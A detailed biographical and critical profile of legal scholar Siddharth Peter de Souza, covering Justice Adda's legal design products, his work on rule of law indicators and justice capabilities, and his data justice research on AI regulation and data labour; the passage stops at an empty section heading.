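# Siddharth Peter de Souza, legal scholar and founder of Justice Adda

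## Legal training and the founding of Justice Adda

Siddharth Peter de Souza is an Indian-trained legal scholar who works on access to justice, legal technology and the governance of data. He has been Assistant Professor in AI and Society at the University of Warwick since January 2025. He founded Justice Adda, an Indian social enterprise that makes legal information for people without legal training. On his University of Warwick staff page, *Siddharth de Souza*, he says he is particularly interested in the barriers people face in their everyday dealings with the law, and in working with those people to design ways to overcome them.

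An example from Indian law can explain three terms that recur in de Souza's work. If a family marries off a daughter at fifteen, she has until two years after she comes of age to ask a district court to annul the marriage under the Prohibition of Child Marriage Act of 2006.

*Access to justice* is people's practical ability to resolve legal problems and obtain remedies, in courts or elsewhere. The girl has a legal right, but her access to justice depends on whether she has heard of the Act, can get to the court and can pay for the journey. In *Technology, Innovation and Access to Justice*, De Souza and Spohr (2020) identify such obstacles: cost, distance, not knowing one's entitlements, courts without enough money or staff, and statutes too complicated for ordinary litigants to use.

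*Legal pluralism* is the coexistence of several legal orders in one society, such as state courts, customary bodies and religious forums. A caste council may treat the girl's marriage as binding regardless of the statute, and a religious forum may apply its own rule. She may have to deal with all of these legal orders. In *Towards a User-centered Engagement with Law*, a review essay on the anthropology of law, de Souza (2018) used the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *niti*, the way a society organises its law, and *nyaaya*, what that law does in people's lives. He wanted scholars to start from *nyaaya*, with the person who uses the law or suffers under it. He added that looking beyond the state does not mean disregarding it.

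*Legal design* is the use of design methods (user research, plain language, illustration, prototypes) to make law usable by non-lawyers. Justice Adda, for example, has published a comic on how to annul a child marriage under the 2006 Act. De Souza (2022), in *The Spread of Legal Tech Solutionism and the Need for Legal Design*, sets out the method in four phases. Designers immerse themselves in the users' situation, frame the problem, come up with many possible answers, and revise the chosen one as users respond. The framing probably matters most, because a comic helps a girl who does not know the law much more than it helps one who knows it but fears that her parents will throw her out.

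### Delhi, Heidelberg, Cambridge

De Souza took a B.A. in economics at St Stephen's College, Delhi, between 2007 and 2010, then finished an LL.B. at the University of Delhi's Campus Law Centre in 2013. He spent the second half of that year in Beijing as a research intern with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). From January to July 2014 he clerked at the High Court of Delhi for Justice S. Muralidhar, who had written a book on poverty and legal aid. These dates come from a CV from de Souza's doctoral years, Humboldt University of Berlin's *Siddharth Peter de Souza, LL.M. (Cambridge)*.

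During the clerkship he wrote a short post on wrongful convictions, which appears on his author page at the Oxford Human Rights Hub, *Siddharth Peter de Souza*. The Supreme Court of India had just acquitted all six men whom the lower courts had convicted of the attack on the Akshardham temple in Gandhinagar. The judges expressed anguish at how investigators had handled the case, and de Souza asked in his title whether anguish was enough, raising the question of what remedy a court owes people after admitting that the system wronged them.

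In August 2014 he moved to Heidelberg on a German Chancellor Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and worked at the Max Planck Foundation for International Peace and the Rule of Law until September 2015. An article on informal justice systems came out of that period and led towards his doctorate. He studied for an LL.M. in international law at Cambridge from October 2015 to June 2016, then began the doctorate in Berlin in October 2016.

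### A venture older than the Cambridge degree

De Souza founded Justice Adda in July 2015, while he was still in Heidelberg and three months before the Cambridge course began. In Hindi and Bengali, an *adda* is a place where people meet and talk. Cambridge Social Ventures, a programme for social enterprises at the university's business school, supported Justice Adda and lists it among its past ventures.

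The programme's profile, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Justice Adda*, describes the original idea as making human rights information accessible and useful in South Asia. Justice Adda worked for government bodies, charities and companies that needed legal content put into plain language. It offered them backgrounders, infographics, instruction manuals, animation, websites and apps, along with advice on communicating about human rights. The team included lawyers, designers, coders and social scientists, some of them trained at Parsons in New York or at India's National Institute of Fashion Technology. Team members had previously worked for UNDP, Oxfam and the Government of Delhi.

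The organisation that commissions a manual is the client, while the person who needs it usually pays nothing and has no say in the contract. This is in tension with De Souza's method, which puts the person who needs the manual first. Justice Adda's best-known products are free to the public, which eases the problem, though somebody still has to fund them.

### Mapping intolerance, 2016–17

One of de Souza's early projects was only loosely connected to law. In March 2016 he and four co-founders, including the Cambridge geographers Saba Sharma and Nida Rehman, launched Intolerance Tracker, a website where anyone could map incidents of intolerance in South Asia. Its three partners were Justice Adda, the student and staff group Cambridge South Asia Watch, and the mapping platform Timescape. In their launch statement, *Intolerance Tracker*, de Souza and Sharma (2016) argued that lynchings, bans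 and police beatings fade from memory because news outlets report each one as a separate event, and that a shared map might help readers see what the events had in common.

In Herald Goa's interview *Intolerance Tracker*, de Souza and his team explained how the tracker worked. A user logged in, described the event, gave its place and date, and tagged the people targeted (by religion, caste, gender, activism and so on) and the perpetrators (police, other government actors, companies, social groups, individuals). Users could apply more than one tag. Every entry needed a link to a news report, and moderators reviewed the entries every couple of days.

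By November 2016 the map held over 300 incidents from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal. De Souza, Sharma and Rehman published the first results in The Conversation as *What we've found by mapping incidents of intolerance across South Asia*. A government was a key perpetrator in 86 cases, and 64 of those targeted people whose views seemed to challenge the state. Six months later the map held close to 400 incidents. In *Geographies of racism, fascism and intolerance in South Asia* (2017), de Souza, Rehman, Sharma and Timescape's Vaibhav Bhawsar attributed more than a third of the incidents to government actors, a category that now included the police.

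These proportions are limited evidence, for reasons the founders openly acknowledged. Every entry needed a press report, so the map reflected press coverage as well as events, and newspapers rarely report everyday caste or gender discrimination. Volunteers also chose what to upload, so a third of the entries does not represent a third of the intolerance in South Asia. The map can establish that states silence critics in similar ways in several neighbouring countries, which was closer to the founders' original point. Growth also slowed sharply, from 300 entries in the first half-year or so to fewer than 100 in the next, as is common for projects that depend on volunteers. The founders returned to the project in a book on crowdsourced maps that de Souza, Rehman and Sharma edited; their own chapter, with Nooreen Reza, is *Archiving violence, understanding hate in South Asia with intolerance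 tracker* (2020).

### The argument with Varsha Aithala about legal aid

De Souza's most frequent co-author on Indian courts is Varsha Aithala, now an assistant professor at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru. She has also been part of Justice Adda, which she refers to as "we" on her *Current research projects* page. In July 2018 they published *Can Technology Finally Deliver on India's Legal Aid Promise* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

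The Indian Constitution guarantees free legal aid, yet around 53 percent of court cases had been pending for more than two years, and over 8 percent for more than ten. About 70,000 graduates joined the legal profession every year, but very few took legal aid work, because it paid little and India had hardly any tradition of pro bono work. Aithala and de Souza therefore looked for an approach that did not rely on lawyers' goodwill. India was expected to have 500 million internet users by June 2018. Its law firms already used software to draft documents, and its lawyers found clients through online marketplaces, but no private company had built anything comparable for people who needed legal aid. Digital tools might give them reliable information and reduce the cost of a dispute.

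After arguing for such tools, the article reviews those the government had already started to build. Under the E-Courts project, which began in 2010, the authorities spent only about 6.4 billion of the 9.35 billion rupees available for the first phase. A website for lawyers willing to take free cases had attracted 224 of them by February 2018. Nyaya Mitra, a scheme that was to send retired judges and officials to help clear cases more than ten years old, had officially started in 227 districts but had engaged only 15 people in 2017. Tele-Law, which connects villagers with lawyers by video, did best, with advice given in 10,703 of 13,947 registered cases, though nobody measured the quality of the advice.

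Aithala and de Souza concluded that technology could work only if judges, lawyers, legal aid authorities and especially litigants trusted it and had reasons to use it. Software in local languages would be a first step. The evidence fits that conclusion reasonably well, but one inference is harder to explain. From the 224 lawyers, they inferred that a platform must pay lawyers and help their careers, yet this one already promised volunteers priority in appointments to judicial posts. Either lawyers did not believe the promise or few of them wanted to be judges, but the article does not establish which.

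Both authors later grew more sceptical. By 2022 de Souza was writing about "legal tech solutionism", the habit of offering generic technical fixes for barriers with social or institutional causes. In *Reforming the Indian Bar* (August 2025), Aithala and Karthik Suresh argued that technology can repair particular procedures but cannot correct the misaligned incentives of the Indian legal profession. The free-case website already had this weakness.

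### Two products, and what a user can do with them

*Law and Everyday Life* is a learning kit for people aged 15 to 24. It consists of a 79-page workbook, a template for running a workshop and a set of infographics. Aparna Mehrotra and Naomi Jose edited it, Siddhi Gupta designed and illustrated it, and seven contributors wrote its five chapters. The People's Archive of Rural India summarises the chapters in a library entry of the same name, dated 2024.

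The chapters start with places and situations and then introduce the statutes. Mehrotra, Jose and de Souza begin with the home, the school, the workplace and the street, and with a young person's rights and duties in each. Sumedha Ray Sarkar teaches the Constitution partly through thought experiments. In one, she asks whether someone who loses a government job without explanation has a right to know why, and then introduces the relevant article. Talha Abdul Rahman uses flowcharts to explain the courts, including how to meet a lawyer, how to enter a courtroom and what may go wrong there. In the last chapter, Maansi Verma covers elections and the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens demand official records, and suggests activities between elections, such as petitioning policymakers or forming a collective.

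Abhinav Sekhri's chapter on criminal law has the clearest example of a rule that a reader can act on. Sekhri explains how to file a First Information Report (FIR), the document with which Indian police record a serious crime and open a case, and tells victims that they are entitled to a free copy. A seventeen-year-old can use that information at a police station. The chapter dated quickly because it introduces the Penal Code of 1860, the Evidence Act of 1872 and the Criminal Procedure Code of 1973, all of which India replaced in July 2024. Victims are still entitled to a free copy, but the section numbers have changed, and a legal handbook of this kind needs regular new editions to stay safe to use.

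Sabha is a board game in which each player plays a member of the Indian Parliament trying to get a bill passed. The name means "assembly" and forms part of the names of both houses, the Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha. Justice Adda's lawyers, designers and social scientists developed the game over nine months with parliamentary experts and game developers. The Hanns Seidel Foundation India, the local office of a German political foundation, supported the work. Anyone can download and print the game for free.

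The game turns rules into action by making players get through the stages of a bill to finish, whereas a textbook reader can skim them. However, it teaches players a job that almost none of them will ever hold. Verma's chapter, which covers petitions and information requests, is closer to what a citizen can do right away, and it would make sense to use the two together in a classroom.

Smaller products apply the same approach to other texts. De Souza, Payal Chandra, Rachit Sharma and Aithala turned Justice Adda's own terms and conditions into an illustrated version. De Souza explains why in a 2022 article. In 2017 the Australian consumer group Choice hired an actor to read aloud all 73,198 words of the terms for Amazon's Kindle, which took him nine hours. De Souza argues that somebody chose to write the terms that way, and that the choice protects one side. He points to a bolder remedy in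 South Africa, where fruit pickers sign legally binding employment contracts in the form of comics. Justice Adda took far less risk by illustrating its own website terms. In 2022 it also published *Covid 19 and the Constitution*.

Aithala and de Souza had faulted Tele-Law because nobody checked the quality or effect of its advice, and the available accounts of Justice Adda's game and toolkit don't measure their effect either. Deepak Dhawan's *Parliament Board Game 'Sabha'*, written for the foundation that had supported the game, describes launches in Delhi and Bangalore in January 2023 and a contest at Christ University's Delhi campus, where students played with great enthusiasm in groups of five or six. It mentions a plan to give 100 sets to schools, universities and other institutions, but no number of downloads and no test of what players had learned. The archive's entry on the toolkit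 likewise covers its contents and not its readers. The best support for the method is indirect. The legal designer Stefania Passera, whom de Souza cites, found that people understand a contract better with diagrams than from prose alone. Whether that applies to teenagers learning criminal procedure could be tested cheaply by giving the workbook to one class and not to another, then asking both how to get a copy of an FIR.

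Justice Adda has continued since de Souza moved to Warwick, and now belongs to Jusadd Innovation Lab LLP. On its links page, it still offers content, design and technology to campaigners, development organisations and legal institutions. Its catalogue has expanded to include data rights, reproductive health and climate law. In November and December 2025 it ran a course on spatial planning in Goa over four Saturdays at a local law college, and it has also invited registrations for a workshop on how children imagine and experience AI. De Souza still presented himself as its founder when he visited Hong Kong in May 2026, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Siddharth de Souza*.

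## The Berlin doctorate and the book on measuring the rule of law

De Souza's doctorate grew out of *Evaluating 'access to justice' in informal justice systems* (2015), a 36-page article from his time in Heidelberg in which he proposed a framework for judging how much access to justice people get from customary and traditional courts. Tilmann Röder, a Max Planck lawyer who discussed the project with de Souza over the years, explains in *Informal Justice Systems* why such a framework might be useful. He writes that councils of elders and indigenous courts settle disputes across large parts of the world. Local people regard them as legitimate, but their relations with state courts are often poor, especially where the state does not recognise them. Organisations that promote the rule of law had begun to work with these forums anyway, and an organisation that supports a council of elders needs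 some way to tell whether it treats people well.

De Souza kept that aim when he started at Humboldt University in October 2016. According to his author profile at The Conversation, his doctoral project was an evaluative framework for non-state justice systems, his term for forums based on custom, religion or community practice. The thesis also examined existing measures. On his Humboldt University of Berlin page, de Souza says he studies the politics of transnational legal indicators, including how people construct them and the kind of knowledge they generate.

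Philipp Dann supervised the thesis at the chair of public and comparative law, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gave de Souza a scholarship. From January to March 2018 he visited the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies at Oxford. In the acknowledgements of the resulting book, *Designing Indicators for a Plural Legal World* (2022), he credits the legal theorist William Twining with helping him during the visit to shape the research as a dialogue with existing work on indicators. He also interviewed scholars, activists and a judge in India about the country's judicial data and the place of legal pluralism in its judicial system. By 2021 he had moved to Tilburg University as a postdoctoral researcher, where he completed the book for Cambridge University Press.

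### Where the figure of 5.1 billion comes from

The book opens with an estimate that 5.1 billion people, about two-thirds of humanity, lack meaningful access to justice. De Souza takes this "justice gap" from the 2019 report of the Task Force on Justice, which brought together UN member states, civil society and international organisations. The Task Force counted three groups. At least 253 million people live in extreme injustice: 40 million in modern slavery, 12 million stateless, and 203 million in places so insecure that they can hardly seek justice. Over 1.5 billion have a civil, administrative or criminal problem they cannot resolve. Over 4.5 billion lack a legal identity, secure land tenure or formal employment, and so miss opportunities the law provides.

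These groups add up to more than 6.2 billion, so many people must belong to more than one. Most of the total comes from the group of 4.5 billion. A street vendor without a work contract falls within the gap even if she has never had a dispute. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many people live without the law's protection than of how many the courts have failed. De Souza calls the numbers startling, but he also treats them as an example of his subject, since the Task Force quantified injustice to argue for urgent action.

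### From a survey answer to a ranking

A rule of law indicator is a number or ranking that summarises how well a country's legal system works. One of the best known is the Rule of Law Index of the World Justice Project, an American non-profit organisation. The project's staff break the rule of law into factors they can measure, such as corruption, security and civil justice. They then survey a sample of the general population and a set of legal experts and practitioners. They convert the answers to numbers between 0 and 1, average them within each factor and across the factors, and rank countries by the result.

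Scholars of quantification call the conversion *commensuration*, which means putting unlike things on one scale. It makes comparison possible, but it also hides differences that would be obvious to residents. A country with quick civil courts and brutal police can get the same average as a country with slow courts and decent police.

De Souza examines five more indicators: the Democracy Barometer, the Hague Model of Access to Justice, the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, the World Bank's governance indicators and the United Nations' rule of law indicators. He traces the field back to the 1970s, when the American legal scholars John Henry Merryman and Lawrence Friedman worked with the US Agency for International Development on a project that included quantitative study of legal systems. From the 1980s the World Bank built tools to assess how effectively countries used development aid.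 The Bank treated law as a means to economic growth and asked mainly whether a legal system protected property rights and gave businesses legal certainty.

Donors use indicators to decide how much aid to give, international organisations use them to identify human rights violations and recommend reforms, and politicians use them too. In late 2017 India rose 30 places in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi credited his government's reforms. A few months later the Center for Global Development, a think tank, linked the rise to a change in the World Bank's method rather than sustained reform. It found that changes in method also explained Chile's fall in the ranking under President Michelle Bachelet. The World Bank discontinued the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data.

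András Jakab, a legal scholar at the University of Salzburg, argues that a single number is still useful because it sums up complicated questions in a form that the press and people without legal training can use. De Souza accepts much of this. Indicators give people a shared vocabulary for comparing courts, and he thinks they are now too widespread for critics to expect them to disappear. His strategy, which he calls *persistence*, is to keep criticising indicators while building ones that represent more people and more kinds of law.

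### What a court-centred measure misses

De Souza uses a hypothetical indicator to show how the choice of data limits the remedies people consider. The indicator covers the number of pending cases, judges per head, the speed of decisions, and the judiciary's independence and budget. All of these figures describe the supply of justice by state institutions. A minister who reads them will probably hire judges or buy software, because the figures include nothing about people who never went to court.

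That is a large omission in many countries, where people take disputes to elders, caste councils or religious bodies, which are often cheaper, closer and more familiar than a court. Development agencies long saw these alternatives as an obstacle to a strong state. They spent billions of dollars on building courts, training judges and drafting laws that had worked elsewhere, and the results repeatedly disappointed them. De Souza argues that most indicators are based on the same assumption, that a good justice system looks like a well-run set of Western state institutions. His main case study is India, where the national data come from sources such as the Supreme Court's National Judicial Data Grid and the National Crime Records Bureau. He objects to the *managerialism* of such data, which encourages officials to treat justice as moving cases along.

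The criticism applies to some of the six indicators more than others. The Hague Model already measures what people experience on their "paths to justice", and the World Justice Project polls ordinary people as well as experts. The project's staff had also seen the gap that de Souza describes. They defined informal justice as a separate factor, but left it out of the scores because it was so hard to compare across countries.

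### The justice capabilities framework

De Souza's alternative uses the capability approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges development and justice by what people are actually able to do and be. Under this approach, it matters whether a woman who takes a dispute to an elder could have gone to court instead. One woman may choose the elder because she trusts the elder more, while another has no choice because she cannot afford the bus to town.

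In the *justice capabilities framework*, de Souza describes four stages a person goes through in a dispute: understanding it, negotiating a solution, navigating a procedure and obtaining a resolution. A questionnaire in the book's appendix covers eight capabilities, which can be grouped into two for each stage.

The following example is invented and does not come from the book. Meena's husband dies without a will, and his brothers take over his land. The Hindu Succession Act of 1956 makes her an heir, but she has never heard of it. She complains to the village council, which meets in public. After two meetings, the council decides that she may stay in the house and that the brothers, who keep the land, must give her grain every year.

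A court-centred indicator would contain no trace of this dispute, because nobody filed a case. If Meena had sued, she would have added one case to the backlog, and the district's figures would have become slightly worse at the moment when a widow managed to use the court. The capability framework might record her case like this:

| Stage | Capability | Meena's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the dispute | To name the dispute and acknowledge an injury | Partly: she knows the brothers wronged her, but not that she is an heir |
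| Understanding the dispute | To choose how to resolve it | No: the court is 60 kilometres away and she has no money for a lawyer |
| Negotiating a solution | To strategise | No: nobody advised her |
| Negotiating a solution | To feel valued and be valued | Partly: the council took her complaint seriously, but spoke mostly to her father |
| Navigating the procedure | To relate to how the forum works | Yes: she knows the council and its language |
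| Navigating the procedure | To share her side | Partly: she spoke only when a member asked her something |
| Obtaining a resolution | To enforce it | Yes: the neighbours would notice if the grain stopped |
| Obtaining a resolution | To belong afterwards | Yes: she still lives in the village and gets on with her in-laws |

A reformer who read these answers would want to tell widows about the Act and find someone to advise them before the council meets. This is close to Justice Adda's approach of starting with the user. It is less clear how to weigh the answers against each other. If an analyst scores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and averages the scores, Meena's good relations with her in-laws will offset the loss of her land, which is the same problem with commensuration as before.

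The framework also needs data that courts do not have. Researchers have to interview people about their disputes in their own languages, including people who never took a dispute anywhere. Legal needs surveys already collect some of this data from the public, covering problems that could have a legal solution whether or not respondents think of them as legal. The book's questionnaire shows what data such interviews would collect, and testing it in several places would be a natural next step.

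### Comparison between countries, and the treatment of women

A measure so close to people's lives may be difficult to compare between countries. De Souza replies to critics of indicators that a more grounded measure should include the messiness of law in practice, and he still wants a global indicator. The eight capabilities give interviewers everywhere the same list of topics, but the same answer can mean different things. A widow who depends on her in-laws for food needs "belonging" after a dispute to survive, while it may hardly matter to a tenant in Berlin who has just won a case against a landlord. The framework looks more promising for comparing forums within one region, or one forum before and after a reform, than for ranking countries.

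A more serious worry is that attention to informal forums may lend respectability to bad ones. HiiL, the Hague Institute for Innovation of Law, reports in a policy brief that in some places a woman cannot speak with a man unless a male relative is present, which makes it hard for her to complain about her own family. Most community justice services also hold public hearings, so women may be ashamed to raise sexual abuse or an inheritance dispute. In his discussion of negotiation, de Souza takes up a notorious example, the *khap panchayats* of northern India. Some of these caste and clan councils have punished couples for marrying against their rules.

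The framework partly answers this. Studying a forum is different from endorsing it, and questions about choice, respect and the chance to speak should expose a council that silences women and may help reformers improve it. Sharifa Khanam, one of the activists de Souza interviewed, founded a council for Muslim women in Tamil Nadu because the existing all-male councils decided marriage and divorce cases without hearing the wives.

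However, people adapt to what they can get, so a woman who never expected to speak may say that the council treated her well. Sen made this point against economists who measured welfare by satisfaction, and it was one of his reasons for looking at capabilities. A questionnaire about experiences can have the same problem unless it also covers facts, such as who spoke at the hearing and what the journey to court would have cost.

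None of the eight headings directly covers whether the outcome was fair, although the book's conclusion does discuss the framework's substantive side. The more recent *Legal capability and access to civil justice* (Pleasence and Balmer, 2026), which also draws on Sen, defines legal capability as being free and able to find one's way through the law and get a legal problem resolved fairly. Meena's result is poor by that standard, however content she is with it. Someone then has to decide what counts as fair, and de Souza has good reason to be wary of leaving that to outside experts. Still, a measure that doesn't distinguish a fair settlement from a tolerable one would be of limited use to Meena.

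*Legal Capabilities*, an article in the *Journal of Human Development and Capabilities*, argues that many writers on legal capability claim to follow Sen without a proper basis, and that the term at first meant little more than legal literacy. De Souza's framework mostly avoids this criticism because, although strategising in a negotiation is a skill, choosing a forum and belonging afterwards depend on money, distance and other people.

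Researchers are still working on the problem he took up in 2015. In *Beyond the courtroom*, Balarabe (2026) builds another framework for evaluating community justice by comparing South Africa's Community Advice Offices with Bolivia's Indigenous jurisdictions.

### An early article on legal AI

During the doctorate, de Souza also published *Unpacking the black box* (2018), a six-page article in the *Journal of the Oxford Centre for Socio-Legal Studies*. The trade publication Legal Futures quoted it at length in *Call for legal AI to have “ethical black box” to explain decisions*. Lawyers were already using AI for research, document review and prediction. De Souza warned that developers' prejudices could be hidden in systems so complex that even their creators struggled to understand them. He gave the example of an algorithm that American judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to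 reoffend. Journalists reported in 2016 that it overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white ones.

As remedies, he proposed that companies bring sociologists, designers, historians and psychologists into their development teams to challenge engineers' assumptions. He suggested they might also build in an "ethical black box", an idea from robotics. It would log data, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision.

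Later writers have questioned how much it matters to see inside an algorithm. Dancy (2023), in *Artificial Justice*, argues that to justify using an algorithm, people need to know how accurate it is, how it distributes the risk of error and, for predictions about a person's conduct, which facts influence the result. They can learn all of this by testing the algorithm, without examining its code. De Souza's own example supports Dancy, since the journalists found the bias by comparing risk scores with what defendants later did. A recorder would help more when a defendant contests a decision and wants to know what happened in his own case.

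Jessica Eaglin, in *Opening the Black Box*, cautions against concentrating on particular technologies when legal and social structures sustain racial inequality. De Souza's call for sociologists was only a small step toward addressing those structures, because he wanted them to help improve the product. He published the article four years before ChatGPT and returned to the politics of data at greater length in Tilburg.

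### *Mutinies for Equality*

De Souza's other large project in Berlin was *Mutinies for Equality* (2021), a book on law and gender in India that he edited with Tanja Herklotz, a colleague at Dann's chair. The authors met in Berlin in the autumn of 2018. The book's fourteen chapters cover subjects that include surrogacy, bar dancers in Mumbai, Muslim divorce law and sexual harassment at work. The editors argue that people outside courts and parliament increasingly drive change, and that studying those institutions alone will not show how a reform affects everyday life. According to The Book Review's *Gendered Conundrums of Law*, they chose "mutinies" to recognise the many battles for gender equality in India and what those battles mean for wider change.

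Kalindi Kokal's chapter is the closest to de Souza's thesis. In *Turning to the State*, Kokal (2021) writes that community mediation survives in Indian cities, both as an alternative to the courts and alongside them, and that people prefer conciliation most often in family disputes. This matters for the argument about indicators because court figures therefore miss disputes in cities too, where a court may be nearby.

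The reviewer for The Book Review had a reservation about Krithika Ashok's chapter on property, which covers cases from 1882 to the present without treating the Constitution of 1950 as a break. The reviewer thought the Constitution's principle of equality gives scholars a reason to separate colonial from later case law, even if the courts cite both without distinguishing between them.

In De Souza's own chapter, he and Medha Srivastava-Kehrer examine why India has so few women judges. They criticize the appointment process, in which a small group of senior judges selects new members of the higher courts. They recommend an intersectional approach to appointments that considers gender together with other sources of disadvantage, such as caste.

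## Data justice research at Tilburg

By 2021, de Souza held a post at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), a Dutch research institute of about 80 people. He worked on a global data justice project led by Linnet Taylor, Tilburg's professor of international data governance. The project ran from March 2018 to February 2023 on a European Research Council grant, according to Tilburg University's *Global Data Justice*. His earliest publication in the European Union's record of the project, CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data*, dates from 2021. He stayed at TILT until he left for Warwick.

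*Data justice* is the study of fairness in how data makes people visible, represents them and affects their treatment. Taylor and Mukiri-Smith write in *Global Data Justice* that its supporters want to base the rules for data technologies on social justice rather than, for example, economic growth. The project studied what people in different parts of the world consider just treatment through data, and whether a common framework could accommodate their views. Like de Souza's thesis, it started from Sen's capability approach. Its summary on CORDIS lists three dimensions of freedom: being visible or invisible, using digital technology or avoiding it, and not suffering discrimination.

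India's biometric identity programme, Aadhaar, involves all three. Families that cannot register may lose their food rations because the database has no record of them, and families that would rather not hand over their fingerprints may have to because they need the rations. The people who cannot register often belong to groups that were already badly off.

In these years De Souza also made a podcast series on digital rights and wrote a playbook for civil society organisations, both with Gargi Sharma, and in 2022 he and Abigaïl de Rijp won a university grant of 30,000 euros for an Access to Justice Tech and Design Lab (TILT, 2023). His Tilburg staff page also lists him as a researcher at FemLab.Co, an initiative on women's work in the digital economy. His University of Warwick page lists two undated consultancies, one advising the United Nations Development Programme on data exchange systems,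 which let organisations share records, and the other advising the International Development Law Organization on digital innovation and the rule of law.

### The study for the European Parliament

In 2022 the European Parliament was considering three laws on data and artificial intelligence: the AI Act, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act. Its panel on science and technology asked the Tilburg project for advice. *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include de Souza and Taylor, compared how governments around the world treat data. China, Russia and India treat it as a strategic national asset. The United States and Singapore let companies trade it much like property. Most data protection laws, including the EU's, protect personal data and let other data move freely.

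The paper questions whether anyone can still draw a firm line between personal and other data. It gives the example of satellite images of settlements in South Sudan, which showed no identifiable person. After the images were hacked, militias could use them to find communities they had not yet attacked.

The study then examines six alternatives, most of them still pilots:

| Model | Who decides about the data | Example | Main difficulty |
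|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | A public body | Barcelona's contracts with service providers, which give the city access to their data | High cost of the infrastructure |
| Data collaborative | An independent third party acting for companies and public bodies | More than 200 cases, mainly in health, transport and humanitarian aid | Companies can dominate the third party |
| Data commons | A community or sector, under shared rules | Vaccination records that doctors share with health authorities | Companies can pose as stewards and keep control |
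| Data cooperative | The members | Stocksy, a photographers' cooperative | Some members have more power than others |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | An Indigenous people, under its own norms | The Māori agreement with New Zealand's statistics office | Slow progress beyond official statistics |
| Personal data sovereignty | Each individual | Identity tools that use blockchain | Data remains a commodity |

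The authors do not recommend any of these models as a complete solution, because a technology company can set up a data trust too. They want legislators to first choose a public good, such as fair access to housing, and then choose the tool that serves it. They propose four benchmarks: stronger public infrastructure and public goods, inclusiveness, a way for people to contest decisions and hold someone accountable, and responsibility for effects in other countries.

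They objected mainly that the draft AI Act treated AI as a product and the public as its consumers, although someone turned down by a bank's software has not bought it and may not know it exists. They suggested human rights assessments before an organisation uses a system, monitoring afterwards, and a right for individuals and groups to complain about the organisation. They also wanted the EU to ban emotion recognition in every setting because they considered it pseudoscience. They wanted the Data Act to give researchers, public bodies and the media access to company data in the public interest. The draft gave access only to public bodies, and only in emergencies.

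The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 includes some of the changes the study proposed. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority, and public bodies must assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety, but allows it elsewhere. Many organisations had lobbied for similar changes, so the overlap is weak evidence that the study influenced the Act.

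The study also proposed that unions, associations and municipalities take over part of the oversight, because data protection authorities were already overloaded. A tenants' association may well notice a pattern of harm before a regulator does. Municipalities are a more awkward choice because Dutch cities took part in SyRI, a system for predicting welfare fraud that the study criticises and that a court stopped in 2020. The four authors later reworked their comparison as a journal article, *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*.

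### Technology firms in public roles

During the pandemic, the same team studied *sector transgressions*, their term for a technology company using its infrastructure to move into public functions outside its usual business. The European AI Fund commissioned the team's report on these moves, *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), which de Souza wrote with Lopez Solano, Martin, Franklyn Ohai and Taylor. The fund's *Tech and Covid grants synthesis* (2022) describes sector transgressions as technology-led and market-driven.

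A Greek case fits the definition. During the first wave of Covid-19, Greece's minister for digital transformation signed an agreement with Palantir, an American data analysis company known for its work with armed forces and intelligence agencies. As The Guardian's *Seeing stones* reported, Palantir offered its software for free and gained access to vast amounts of personal data. The government did not register the agreement on its procurement system or carry out a data impact assessment, and the public heard about the deal nine months later.

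*Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?* (Taylor, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why civil society struggles to resist such moves. Cheap and efficient infrastructure attracts governments, and Palantir's was free. Governments had also loosened their controls on private companies that provide public services, which made many transgressions legal. Finally, companies and governments can use privacy as a defence. If the data is secure, the matter seems settled, even though nobody has discussed whether a military contractor should be doing the work.

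Data protection law still helped critics in Greece to some extent, because EU law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and they could point out that it was missing. But data protection law gave them no way to object that the health service might come to depend on Palantir.

### Kenyan data workers and colonial hierarchies

*Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (De Souza, Mukiri-Smith and Taylor, 2024) is about the countries that supply the data industry with cheap labour, minerals and land. It introduces a special issue of ten papers in TILT's journal, *Technology and Regulation*. Hellen Mukiri-Smith was a researcher at TILT and had already written about Kenya's data protection law.

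The article opens with a petition to Kenya's National Assembly in July 2023. Kenyan workers had labelled violent, racist and sexist material for OpenAI through an outsourcing company. They earned about two dollars an hour and did not have adequate preparation or safeguards. The petitioners asked the assembly to investigate.

The three editors argue that the problem extends beyond one bad employer. In their account, colonial rule left many countries unable to afford their own digital infrastructure, so foreign companies now provide the connections and the jobs on terms that suit themselves. They also cite Venezuela, where people took up data labelling at very low wages as the economy collapsed. In Chile and Uruguay, people protested in 2023 against data centres that would use scarce water during a drought.

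Venezuela fits the argument less well than Kenya. It became independent two centuries ago, and its economy collapsed only in the 2010s, so a recent crisis seems to be enough to attract this kind of work. Kenya strongly supports a narrower point, that data protection law does little for workers who read disturbing material all day. The country has had a Data Protection Act since 2019, but such a law protects the people the data describes. The editors therefore want governments to regulate the whole chain of production.

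They call the underlying structure *coloniality*, a term the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced for power relations that outlast colonial rule. Quijano described control over four areas: the economy, authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. *Decolonial* work tries to expose and undo that control. In law, the editors find coloniality wherever one state's rules and categories displace another's. They also find it in scholarship, where experts follow regulation in Europe, the United States and China closely and judge other countries' laws against it. De Souza had objected to a similar habit in rule of law indicators.

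They find coloniality in the idea that companies can separate data from the people it describes and trade it. Their most extreme examples come from reports by Amnesty International and +972 Magazine on Israel's use of facial recognition to control Palestinians' movements and of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza.

### Brussels and Bletchley

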